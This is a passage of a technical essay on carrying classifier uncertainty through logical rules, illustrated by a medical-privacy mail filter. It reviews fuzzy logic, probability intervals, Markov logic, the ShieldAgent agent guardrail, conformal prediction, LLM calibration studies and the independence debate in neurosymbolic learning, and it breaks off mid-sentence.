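The probability that the message is forbidden is 0.35 if the possible reasons for permitting it never overlap. There is then a 10% chance that it lacks health information, a 20% chance that it identifies nobody, a 5% chance that the recipient is internal and a 30% chance that consent stands, which add up to a 65% chance that it is permitted. The probability that it is forbidden is 0.80 if every withdrawal cancels a real consent and the reasons overlap as much as possible.

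Both fuzzy values fall strictly between the limits of this range, because minimum-based logic uses the upper limit for "and" but the lower limit for "or", and Łukasiewicz logic does the reverse. If patients can withdraw only consent they have given, "no standing consent" has a probability of exactly 0.8, and the lower limit for "forbidden" rises to 0.45, which equals the Łukasiewicz value.

An interval is enough for a decision if it lies entirely on one side of the cut-off. With the cut-off of 0.1, which is based on how bad each error is, the filter should block the example message however the predicates are related. The same holds whenever a wrong send is at least 1.9 times as bad as a wrong block. With a cut-off of 0.5, the interval includes values on both sides, so the message should go to a reviewer.

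Partial knowledge of dependence narrows the range, sometimes only slightly. If x comes from an address lookup independent of everything else, the range becomes 0.38 to 0.76. Calculating rule by rule can make a range wider than necessary when rules share a predicate. It puts the probability that the message is sensitive between 0.85 and 1, although the true upper limit is 0.9, the probability of health information. In general, finding the tightest limits requires optimising over the possible worlds, as in Hailperin's method.

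Adding premises tends to widen the interval, an effect Wallmann and Kleiter call degradation. The interval for "personal health data" is 0.70–0.80. Adding the external recipient widens it to 0.65–0.80, and adding consent widens it to 0.35–0.80.

The same thing can happen when a new premise is strong evidence against the conclusion. In their example, three premises have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the conclusion has a probability of 0.8 if all three are true. All three are true with a probability of at least 0.65, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. Nothing is known about the conclusion in the remaining 0.35, so the upper limit is 0.52 + 0.35 = 0.87. If a fourth premise with a probability of 0.8 is added, and the conclusion has a probability of only 0.1 when all four are true, the range moves down to between 0.045 and 0.595, but its width grows from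 0.35 to 0.55.

Ignoring the fourth premise would give a narrower range and a worse answer. With ten premises at 0.9, the range for the conclusion is 0 to 1. Wallmann and Kleiter conclude that probability logic is weak for decision making and needs additional principles. The filter would probably need measurements of which errors occur together.

### Weighted rules

All the methods so far treat the rules as certain. Markov logic, which Richardson and Domingos introduced in 2006, gives each rule a weight instead. A world's probability is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies, so breaking a rule makes a world less likely but not impossible. An infinite weight makes a rule strict.

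Suppose a message certainly contains personal health data and goes to an external recipient. Let the prohibition (rule 2) have a weight of 2, the permission from consent (rule 3) a weight of 3 and the prohibition after withdrawal (rule 4) a weight of 4. If D is the weight of the rules that permitting the message would break, minus the weight of those that forbidding it would break, then

**probability of "forbidden" = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))**

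| Consent | D | Probability of "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|
| never given | 2 | 0.88 |
| given | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0.27 |
| given and withdrawn | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 0.95 |

The weights reproduce the priorities here, but they may not when more rules apply because, unlike priorities, weights add up. If a second prohibition of weight 2 also applied to a message with valid consent, D would be 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the probability of "forbidden" would be 0.73. The two prohibitions together would override the rule of weight 3, even though it was supposed to take priority over both.

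A message to which no rule applies also gets D = 0 and so a 0.5 probability of being forbidden, whereas defeasible logic and ProbLog would leave it permitted. Averaged over all 32 combinations of the example message's facts, these weights give "forbidden" a probability of 0.61, of which 0.12 comes from combinations in which no prohibition applies. A default rule in favour of permission reduces this, but its weight also counts against every prohibition, so the designer has to adjust the other weights.

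Weighted rules can also change the probabilities of the facts they use. Suppose health information has a score of 0.9, "forbidden" starts at a probability of 0.5, and a rule of weight 2 says that health information makes sending forbidden. Worlds with health information and no prohibition become less probable because they break the rule. This lowers the probability of health information to 0.84, even though there is no new evidence about the message's content. Such a change can help when the rule describes which facts tend to occur together, but it makes little sense for a prohibition, because forbidding something is no evidence that it is absent.

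*R²-Guard* (2024) uses Markov logic to filter prompts to language models. Classifiers estimate the probability that a prompt is unsafe in each of several categories. Rules that link the categories to each other or to the verdict then combine these estimates into an overall probability. Uncertainty about a category can therefore affect the result, whereas the same group's later system for AI agents removes that uncertainty before reaching its conclusion.

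### ShieldAgent's rule circuits

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, describe a system that checks each action of an AI agent on the web against written policies. It prepares the rules in four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits a policy document into separate policies, each with its definitions, scope, text and source.
2. It translates each policy into a rule in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until". One rule from GitLab's handbook says that if data is confidential and the user is not authorised, the agent must not delete it.
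3. The model rewrites vague rules so that a program can check their predicates, and merges duplicates. It alternates between the two until nothing changes or the budget runs out, and experts may then correct the result.
4. The system groups the rules by the action they concern and learns a weight for each from actions labelled safe or unsafe.

The translation can go wrong in step 2. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to express "only authorized users can access personal data" as a rule that authorisation and a legitimate need imply access, which reverses the policy. An unauthorised user who opens the data doesn't break this rule, but an authorised user with a legitimate need who doesn't open it does. Later refinement might correct such a rule, but if it doesn't, even perfect classifiers won't prevent these errors.

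When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for it and gives every predicate about the situation a value of true or false. To do this it searches the agent's history, asks models yes-or-no questions and calls content moderation tools. It then uses Markov logic to compare two worlds that differ only in whether the agent acts, and allows the action if

**P(agent acts) − P(agent does not act) ≥ ε**

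where ε is a limit that the user sets.

If the deletion rule has a weight of 2 and the two probabilities are assumed to add up to 1, the difference is 0 for an authorised user, because neither world breaks the rule. For an unauthorised user, acting breaks the rule and the difference is 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76. A limit of −0.5 would allow the deletion for the authorised user and block it for the unauthorised one. If the system turns a score for "authorised" into true or false at 0.5, moving the score from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the difference from 0 to −0.76. If the circuit averaged over both possibilities instead, the difference would move only from −0.37 to −0.39. The circuit's probabilities therefore reflect the weights of the rules but not how doubtful the facts were.

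Training can partly hide this problem. If the system often blocks safe deletions because the authorisation check fails, training will tend to lower the weight of the deletion rule. The lower weight then applies to every deletion, including those where the reading is not in doubt.

Chen and colleagues expect "physical rules" to give some protection against classifier errors. These rules state how facts are related, such as that private data counts as "red data" under GitLab's policy. If the system reads a file as private but not as red data, the readings violate this rule. But both worlds being compared contain the same violation, so the rule reduces their probabilities by the same factor and can't change which is larger. The rule could correct a reading only if the circuit left the value of at least one of the two predicates open.

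The benchmark contains 3,110 sequences of agent actions from six web environments, half of them safe and half unsafe. Chen and colleagues produced the unsafe ones by attacking either the agent's memory or the web pages it visited.

| Method | Accuracy, agent attacked | Accuracy, pages attacked | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o prompt with the whole policy | 73.3% | 75.8% | 7.6% and 6.6% |
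| GPT-4o checks every rule | 82.0% | 81.6% | 18.1% and 15.0% |
| GuardAgent, an earlier system | 81.4% | 84.8% | 14.3% and 10.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 91.7% | 5.6% and 4.0% |

The second row is consistent with false positives accumulating across rules, because that method reports a violation as soon as any single check does. It made about 27 queries per case when the agent was attacked. If each query were an independent check, a false positive rate of 0.7% per check would produce the 18.1%.

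ShieldAgent's advantage is large, but it can't be credited to the weighted rules because the system also has refined rules, fine-tuned models for reading predicates, extra tools and a memory of successful checks. Chen and colleagues don't report results with the weights switched off, or error rates for individual predicates. One could measure error propagation by flipping known predicate values and counting how many decisions change.

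The results also come from a balanced test set. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, ShieldAgent's average accuracy of 91% and false positive rate of 4.8% imply that it misses about 13% of the unsafe ones. If 1% of cases in use were unsafe, about 85% of its alarms would be false. When it guarded a working agent, the share of successful GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so almost half of these tasks still broke a rule. ShieldAgent also led on three existing benchmarks, but according to a caption, the detailed results for one of them, AgentHarm, "have been slightly perturbed", so they are best left out of any comparison.

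### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It doesn't need calibrated scores, because it uses labelled cases to find out how wrong the scores tend to be. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, explain the usual procedure. For a single predicate it goes like this:

1. Take labelled messages that the classifier has not trained on, say 99 of them.
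2. For each, calculate 1 minus the score that the classifier gave to the correct answer. Large values mean bad readings.
3. Sort the values. To allow an error of 10%, take the 90th smallest, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new message, keep every answer for which 1 minus the score is no larger than this value.

The set then contains the true label at least 90% of the time, if the new message comes from the same kind of traffic as the labelled ones. If the classifier is poor, the guarantee still holds but the sets are larger.

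A program passes prediction sets through rules by applying the rules to every combination of answers in the sets and collecting the verdicts. If every set contains the true answer, the collected verdicts include the correct one. This is no longer guaranteed if even one set misses the true answer, so the allowed error has to be divided among the predicates, as in the error budget based on Adams's limit. With five predicates and a total allowed error of 10%, an even split gives each predicate 2%.

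With an allowed error of 2% for each predicate, the filter uses the 98th smallest of the 99 values. Suppose this is 0.75 for every predicate, so the filter keeps any answer with a score of at least 0.25. For the example message, it keeps only "true" for h, i and x and only "false" for w, but it keeps both answers for c. The message is forbidden under one combination and not under the other, so the result is {forbidden, not forbidden}. If the allowed error for consent alone were the full 10%, its value might drop to 0.6. The filter would then discard the consent answer with a score of 0.3 and return {forbidden}, but the total allowed error would rise to 18%.

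The rules sometimes reach a definite conclusion even when some prediction sets are large. For example, if the only answer left for x is "internal", the other four sets don't affect the conclusion.

A 90% guarantee holds on average across messages, but coverage may be much lower for a particular group. If the filter returns both verdicts for half the messages, those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors may fall on the other half, and one in five definite verdicts could be wrong. Because consent is rare, a classifier that always returned {no consent} could meet the guarantee and still miss every real consent. The tester can calibrate separately on messages with and without consent, but needs enough of each.

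Ledaguenel and colleagues avoid dividing the error by treating each complete combination of facts as one answer. The program keeps every combination whose probability exceeds a threshold t. Because probabilities add up to 1, it keeps at most 1/t combinations. A step called semantic filtering then removes those that contradict known facts about the world. With t = 0.045, the program keeps six combinations for the example message, and filtering removes the one in which a patient withdraws consent that she never gave. The guarantee still holds as long as the true facts never contradict this knowledge. A second method, semantic conditioning, rescales the probabilities to fit the knowledge before comparing them with the threshold. This suits models trained in the same way but can be much harder to compute. Ledaguenel and colleagues analyse the computational complexity of both methods but do not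 test them on data.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, calculate one set for the predicates and another for the verdict, then use each to shorten the other. Their method, CoCoCo, removes any verdict that no remaining combination of predicates supports and any combination that leads to no remaining verdict. If the verdict's own set for the example message were {forbidden}, CoCoCo would remove the combination with standing consent. They prove that one round of removals is enough. But both sets have to contain the truth, so with an allowed error of 10% for each, the guarantee falls to 80%.

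They compared CoCoCo with a 2024 method by Ramalingam, Park and Bastani that shortens only the set of verdicts. Both ran on top of DeepProbLog:

| Task | Combinations kept, 2024 method | Combinations kept, CoCoCo | True combination included, CoCoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting symptoms in chest X-rays | 5.3 | 2.9 | 83% |
| Rating restaurants from reviews | 75.1 | 53.5 | 83% |
| Adding handwritten digits, biased examples | 100 | 12.1 | 90% |

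In the first two tasks, the 2024 method included the true combination about 90% of the time, while CoCoCo's shorter sets included it less often. Both methods gave the same sets of verdicts, with about two verdicts or fewer on the X-ray and digit tasks. A reviewer could check three combinations of symptoms but would learn very little from 53 possible readings of a restaurant review. The digit task encourages networks to learn wrong digits that still produce correct sums. The 2024 method therefore kept all 100 pairs of digits, which reflects the uncertainty accurately but is useless to a reviewer.

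CoCoCo's guarantee weakens when the rules are incomplete. In an image task where some pairs of classes, such as dogs and horses, had identical attributes, the guarantee for the verdict fell to 62%, although the prediction set contained the right class 89% of the time.

A variant of CoCoCo uses e-values so that it doesn't have to divide the allowed error among predicates. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 for the true answer, so it exceeds 50 at most 2% of the time. Several e-values can be combined into one, for example by averaging, and a single limit then covers all the predicates. The user can also fix the size of the sets first, and the method then calculates the guarantee. On the X-ray task, Bortolotti and colleagues allowed at most two verdicts and five combinations. The sets contained the right verdict 91% of the time and the right combination 89%, against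 average guarantees of 82% and 77%.

CoCoCo took at most 1.5 times as long as the systems it ran on, but the time needed to list the combinations can grow exponentially with the number of predicates. This hardly matters for the filter's five predicates. A bigger limitation is that only two sets are useful for a yes-or-no verdict, {forbidden} and {not forbidden}. When a message's set contains both verdicts, a person or a rule that weighs how bad each kind of error is must still decide.

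### The methods compared

The weights in the Markov logic row and the threshold in the prediction set row are the illustrative ones used above.

| Method | Output for the example message | Assumptions | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp thresholding of every predicate | forbidden | every rounded reading is right | one pass through the rules | many small doubts disappear |
| Probabilistic logic programming | 0.499 | calibrated scores, independent predicates, certain rules | exponential in the worst case | classifiers that err together make the probability wrong |
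| Minimum-based fuzzy logic | 0.7 | scores are degrees of truth, or each predicate guarantees the more probable ones | one pass | ten doubtful conditions count the same as one |
| Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic | 0.45 | scores are degrees of truth, or doubts never overlap | one pass | long conjunctions fall to 0, and rewording the rules changes the result |
| Probability intervals | 0.35 to 0.80 | calibrated scores, certain rules | one pass if no predicate repeats, otherwise an optimisation | the range becomes too wide to decide anything |
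| Markov logic | 0.61 | suitable weights, calibrated scores | exponential in the worst case, plus training | weak rules together outvote a stronger one |
| Conformal prediction | {forbidden, not forbidden} | labelled cases resemble new ones, certain rules | labelled cases for every predicate, and a growing number of combinations | both verdicts remain, or the errors fall on a rare group |

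## Checking whether the carried probabilities can be trusted

A program that carries probabilities through rules takes the classifiers' scores at face value. Suppose five predicates each score 0.95, but predicates with that score are true only 85% of the time. If a prohibition needs all five and they are independent, the program gives it a probability of 0.95⁵ = 0.77, although it really holds in 0.85⁵ = 44% of such cases. The gap widens at first as the number of predicates grows:

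| Predicates needed | Stated probability | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Crisp thresholding at 0.5 avoids this fault because it turns 0.95 into "true" whether the correct probability is 0.95 or 0.85. A designer who carries probabilities through the chain needs them to be accurate.

The derivatives that DeepProbLog calculates for training also show how much an error in a score changes the probability of the conclusion. In the example message, suppose that the scores for h, i and x are each 0.05 too high and the score for consent is 0.05 too low. Multiplying each error by its derivative gives a total of 0.05 × (0.55 + 0.62 + 0.53 + 0.62) = 0.116, so "forbidden" should have a probability of about 0.38 instead of 0.499. An exact calculation gives 0.39. If the consent score were 0.05 too high instead, the errors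 would partly cancel and the probability would be 0.44.

### Testing and correcting each predicate

Testing a classifier's calibration involves grouping labelled messages by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its messages for which the predicate is true. The expected calibration error is the average gap between these two figures, weighted by the number of messages in each group.

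In a small sample, a classifier's scores can differ from the observed frequencies by chance. If 20 messages score 0.95 and the predicate is true in only 17 of them, the classifier looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated one would do that badly about 8% of the time. If the predicate is true in only 85 out of 100, a calibrated classifier would very rarely do that badly. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, account for chance by simulating labels as if every score were the correct probability and calculating the error that remains, called the noise floor. A calibrated model's measured error should be about equal to the noise floor, though chance can raise it to about 1.5 times that level.

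A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tested Qwen 3-8B on yes-or-no questions about drug targets, and the model gave "yes" a probability near zero in every case. Its calibration error was therefore 9%, the share of cases where the answer was yes. If 5% of messages have consent, a classifier that gives every message a consent score of 0.05 has no calibration error, but it can't tell which messages have consent.

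The usual correction is temperature scaling. It converts a score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a number T, and converts the result back. With T = 1.7, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.85 and 0.8 becomes 0.69. The tester chooses T on one half of the labelled cases and checks it on the other. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't repair a classifier that leans towards "yes" on every question, but adding a constant to the log-odds can.

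Each predicate needs its own correction, because the same model can be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another. Sharma and colleagues found this when they tested six models that return probabilities instead of text. One of them, a commercial model called Jev, was underconfident about phishing emails. The researchers treated a missed attack as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the rule flagged any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a probability above that, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, although about half were harmless. In this case, using Jev's top answer would have been much better than using its probabilities.

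The correction also applies only to the conditions in which the tester measured it. Rewording a rule for ranking support tickets changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, so the designer should settle the wording of a question before calibrating the answers. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that two fine-tuned classifiers had calibration errors of 0.195 to 0.226 on texts unlike their training data. Temperature scaling with labelled examples of the new texts reduced the error to 0.059, while reusing a temperature from the old texts reduced it only to between 0.10 and 0.12. A designer who moves a filter from a hospital's outgoing letters to its chat messages therefore needs to label some chat messages and recalibrate.

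### Language models as yes-or-no classifiers

To get a score from a language model, a program can ask the model to state a probability, read the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes", or ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answer is "yes".

A model's stated confidence is the easiest probability to obtain and often the crudest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), when GPT-6 Sol gave its answer to a medical multiple-choice question a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the answer was correct only 41.1% of the time. Exam questions are harder than deciding whether a recipient is external, but finding consent in a long email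 thread may be as hard as an exam question.

Token probabilities can be unreliable too. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) had models judge whether their answers to scientific questions were true. Many gave probabilities near 1 almost every time, with no meaningful relation to whether the answer was correct. A model may also give one answer label more probability regardless of what the label means. If the labels are A and B, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) randomises which one means "true", so that this bias doesn't systematically favour either answer.

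There is no settled answer to which method is better. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that in models trained with reinforcement learning, stated confidence is usually worse than token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show why such comparisons are fragile. They fixed each model's answer and stated confidence, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read the token probability:

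| Score | Average calibration error | How well it ranks right answers above wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.31 | 0.76 |

In the last column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two token scores have almost the same average calibration error, but for opposite reasons. The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question, usually too low, and 0.73 in the original prompt, always too high. Changing the context reversed which method was better calibrated in eight of 20 combinations of model and dataset. These were open-ended questions, mostly put to small open models, so the figures won't carry over to a consent classifier. But a tester who calibrates token probabilities in one prompt and deploys another has not calibrated the probabilities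 that the deployed prompt produces.

Repeated sampling did better than stated confidence in earlier work that Kim and Kang cite, and the two can be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the most common answer and averages the confidence stated with it. The calibration error was 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones, and fell to 9.7 and 18.2 after training designed to improve calibration. If a model answers with a single word and no reasoning, sampling mostly gives a noisy estimate of its token probability, which the program can read from one call. Sampling adds information when the model reasons before answering or when the wording varies. Even then, a sentence that misleads the model every time will produce perfect agreement on a wrong answer.

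A simple check that needs no labels is to ask the opposite question as well. The probabilities of "the patient consented" and "the patient did not consent" should add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this check on 480 pairs of statements about short texts:

| Model and method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
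| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

For one kind of statement, Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for its negation. If the example message had these probabilities for consent and missing consent, the probability of "forbidden" would be 0.62 if the program used the first and 0.33 if it used the second. The classifier therefore needs to be recalibrated when a predicate is swapped for its negation, even though the swap is harmless in logic.

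### Calibrated predicates that fail together

Even perfectly calibrated scores don't determine the probability of a conjunction. If five predicates each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are true is 0.59 if they are independent, 0.9 if they always hold or fail together, and 0.5 if no two ever fail together. Testing the predicates one at a time can't distinguish these cases. A probability interval from 0.5 to 0.9 would cover them all.

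What matters is whether the predicates are still related among messages with the same scores. Suppose one passage in five is hard to interpret, but the scores don't reflect this. A predicate that scores 0.9 is true 99% of the time in clear passages and 54% of the time in hard ones. Overall, it is true in 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 90% of cases, so every classifier passes its calibration test. All five predicates are true with probability

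**0.8 × 0.99⁵ + 0.2 × 0.54⁵ = 0.77**

rather than 0.59. If the classifiers recognised hard passages and returned 0.99 or 0.54 accordingly, the program could multiply the scores safely.

The same dependence has the opposite effect on alternative routes to a conclusion. If five routes each have a probability of 0.1, a program that assumes independence gives a 0.41 probability that at least one holds. If each route holds 1% of the time in clear passages and 46% of the time in hard ones, the correct probability is 0.23.

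When one model reads an email for all five predicates, it can easily make related errors. If it takes "she" to mean the nurse rather than the patient, it may miss the identification, the consent and the withdrawal together. A garbled attachment affects every question about its contents, and a bias towards "yes" raises every score. Li and colleagues found such a bias in Jev. They asked separately about three labels, only one of which applied, and the three probabilities added up to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. This shows that the errors lean the same way, but the tester still has to count on labelled messages how often two predicates are wrong together.

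Sending each question in a separate request probably won't help. When Li and colleagues put ten questions into one request, Jev's answers changed by 0.012 on average, the same amount as when they repeated a request. Sharma and colleagues also found that extra questions barely affected the answers of the models they tested. Using different models for different predicates may remove a shared bias, but it would not fix the garbled attachment.

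### The argument about independence in training

DeepProbLog and many similar systems assume that predicates are independent given the input. Researchers disagree about how this assumption affects a system trained to recognise predicates using only labelled conclusions or constraints.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that it pushes systems towards overconfidence. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. A network gives the lamps probabilities r and g, and training maximises the probability that the constraint holds, which is 1 − rg under independence. This reaches 1 only if r or g is 0. Training therefore makes the network certain that one particular lamp is off, even if nothing in the image indicates which. An even split between "only red" and "only green" would satisfy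 the constraint too, but two independent probabilities of 0.5 leave a 25% chance that both lamps are on. They prove the same for constraints in general: training reaches its optimum only when the network is certain about enough predicates to guarantee the constraint whatever the others are.

The mail filter would have this problem if a designer trained it on the constraint that nobody can withdraw consent they never gave. For the example message, the filter violates this constraint with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Training on the constraint alone could reduce this to zero by moving the probability of withdrawal to 0 or the probability of consent to 1. Neither change would be based on evidence about the patient, and both would make the filter more likely to release the message.

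In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) reply that the bias comes from training only on examples that satisfy the constraint. They represented the lamps by handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labelled each pair only as permitted or forbidden. When the training data included forbidden pairs, networks that assumed independence learned to classify both lamps almost perfectly. Without forbidden pairs, such networks classified both lamps as off whatever the image showed. A single network that chose among all four combinations, without assuming independence, did badly even with forbidden pairs, because it classified every permitted pair as the same combination. The two researchers also point out that a DeepProbLog program can express any dependence through additional facts and rules.

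van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, answer that the sceptics chose a task without the relevant difficulty. A forbidden pair always consists of two 1s, so it shows the network what a 1 looks like. They used a second task in which the label states only whether the two digits differ. If a network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, all the labels still come out right. In 20 training runs, the independent network always learned the labels, but in 11 it learned the digits the wrong way round, and with great confidence.

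Since the labels can't rule out the swap, a network whose probabilities reflect that uncertainty would, when shown a 0 and a 1, give "0, 1" and "1, 0" a probability of 0.5 each. A network that treats the digits as independent can't do this. It would have to give each digit an equal chance of being 0 or 1, which puts 0.25 on each of the four combinations and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.5. The paper proves that independence allows this kind of uncertainty only when the possible readings agree on some predicates and include every combination of the rest.

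Its results on the two tasks show how much depends on the task and on the training method. Every model in this table got at least 99.7% of the labels right:

| Model and training | Lamps: digits right | Lamps: calibration error | Differing digits: digits right | Differing digits: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard training | 99.9% | 0.2% | 45% | 55% |
| Joint, standard training | 69% | 30% | 54% | 45% |
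| Joint, training that spreads probability evenly | 76% | 0.8% | 46% | 7% |
| One digit at a time, standard training | 99.9% | 0.1% | 45% | 55% |
| One digit at a time, training that spreads probability evenly | 89% | 15% | 51% | 10% |

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Assuming independence did no harm where the labels determined every digit, but otherwise it made the right uncertainty impossible to express. Dropping the assumption wasn't enough by itself, because the joint network with standard training was about as badly calibrated on differing digits as the independent one.

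The argument about training is weak for a filter whose classifiers learn from labelled predicates. The 2025 paper's other objection, that predicates can remain related when part of the input is hidden, still applies. For example, a self-driving car's view may be blocked, or the filter may receive a consent form with a missing page.

### Right verdicts from wrong predicates

Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system reaches the right conclusions from predicates it reads wrongly. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A car that is trained only on when to stop may classify pedestrians as red lights. It still stops every time it should, so no test of its driving decisions reveals the mistake.

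Then someone adds an exception: in an emergency, the car may proceed through a red light if there are no pedestrians. People are crossing, but the network classifies the scene as a red light with no pedestrians, so the car drives on. This happens even though the new rule is correct and the network hasn't changed.

A new rule would cause similar trouble if the filter's networks for health information and identity had swapped roles while learning from verdicts alone. Suppose the organisation later requires encryption for all health information, even if it identifies nobody. The filter would then require encryption for the staff telephone list but let an anonymous diagnosis go out unencrypted. Calibrating the verdicts under the old rules would not have revealed the swap, since those verdicts were right.

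Labelling some cases for each predicate is the most reliable protection, and Marconato and colleagues regard finding a protection that doesn't require much labelling as an open problem. The alternatives in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) make the system uncertain where the labels allow several readings. One alternative trains several networks to differ from one another and combines their answers, which multiplies the computation needed for training. The resulting uncertainty can show a designer that the system may have swapped "health information" and "identity", but only a person can establish which is which.

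### Remedies and their costs

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes independence as a modelling choice rather than a requirement. The direct alternative is to model the predicates jointly, but a full table needs a separate probability for every combination of their values, so it grows quickly as predicates are added. A weighted mixture of models that each treat the predicates as independent needs fewer probabilities. However, the 2024 paper on independence proves that the number of models can still grow exponentially if the mixture has to cover every permitted combination.

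The filter can do better because its formula needs only a few of the combinations. If each question assumes the answers to the earlier ones, the probability of "forbidden" is

**P(x) × P(i given x) × P(h given x, i) × (1 − P(c given x, i, h) × P(not w given x, i, h, c))**

This takes five scores, as before, but doesn't assume independence. The third question, for example, becomes "Given that this message goes outside and identifies someone, does it contain health information?" The scores are hard to calibrate because the later questions apply to fewer messages. The last question applies only to messages that meet all three conditions of the prohibition and in which the patient gave consent at some point, and the earlier example had only 80 of those among 10,000 messages.

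Another remedy is to add the shared cause to the program. For the hard passages, a ProbLog program could contain:

```
0.2::hard.
0.99::h_clear.   0.54::h_hard.
h :- \+ hard, h_clear.
h :- hard, h_hard.
```

With similar lines for the other four predicates, the program gives the conjunction a probability of 0.77. The facts are still independent of each other, but the predicates are not, because all five depend on `hard`. DeepProbLog can represent dependence this way, as the sceptics say, but according to the 2025 reply, tests of such systems usually leave the program as it is. Someone has to identify the cause and estimate its probabilities from labelled messages. Each additional cause can also double the computation, because inference has to cover the rules with and without it.

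The easiest remedy to set up is to calibrate the final conclusion. The tester takes messages to which the program gave a similar probability of "forbidden", finds the share that really were forbidden, and replaces the program's figure with that share. If the program gives 0.59 and 77 out of 100 such messages turn out to be forbidden, the corrected figure is 0.77. This deals with both bad scores and dependence, and the tester doesn't need to know the cause of either. Because forbidden messages are rare, drawing 100 messages from each range of probabilities works better than taking a random sample of all mail.

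The correction is right only on average within each range. The program may give one message 0.59 because five conditions each score 0.9, and another 0.59 because one condition scores 0.59 and the rest are certain. With the hard passages described above, the correct probabilities are 0.77 and 0.59. If both kinds of message are equally common, the correction changes both figures to 0.68.

The correction also has to be redone whenever the rules change, because it corrects the effect of one formula. Suppose a prohibition that needed all five predicates is replaced by one that needs any of them. Dependence made the program's figure too low under the old rule (0.59 instead of 0.77) but makes it too high under the new one (0.41 instead of 0.23), so the old correction would raise a figure that should be lowered. The calibration of the individual predicates remains valid after the change if the questions,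 the model and the kind of mail stay the same.

Redoing the work is easy if the tester has kept the correct answer for every predicate, but a tester who kept only the verdicts has to start labelling again. A program can apply the new rules to the stored answers to find the correct verdicts, and to the stored scores to find the new probabilities. Only predicates that the old rules didn't use need new labels, though a sample drawn to suit the old rules may contain few of the messages that the new rules forbid.

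## Experiments that compare crisp with probabilistic inference

Calibrating scores and modelling how predicates depend on each other take a lot of labelling. A designer who turns every score into true or false at the start can skip much of it. Few experiments have tested whether the extra work leads to better verdicts, and the two most detailed are from 2012 and 2023.

### Surveillance videos

*A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus* (Skarlatidis, Artikis and colleagues, 2012) tests both crisp and probabilistic inference on 28 staged surveillance videos totalling 26,419 frames. For each frame, the system receives simple activities, such as walking or standing still, along with each person's position and orientation. Rules in the event calculus derive four longer activities: two people meeting, two people moving together, a fight, and someone leaving an object behind. For example,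 two people start moving together when both are walking, they are within 34 pixels of each other, and their directions differ by less than 45 degrees. The activity continues until another rule ends it.

The crisp version runs the rules in Prolog, and the probabilistic version runs them in ProbLog. They gave identical results on the original data, in which every simple activity counts as certain. Any difference after adding noise therefore comes from how each version treats uncertain facts.

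The researchers added three kinds of noise, each at 16 levels:

- Smooth noise attaches probabilities to the simple activities.
- Intermediate noise also attaches probabilities to positions and orientations.
- Strong noise also adds walking people who don't exist.

The crisp version deleted every fact that scored below a cut-off and treated the rest as certain. The probabilistic version kept all the scores and applied the same cut-off to its conclusions. With a cut-off of 0.5, they compared as follows:

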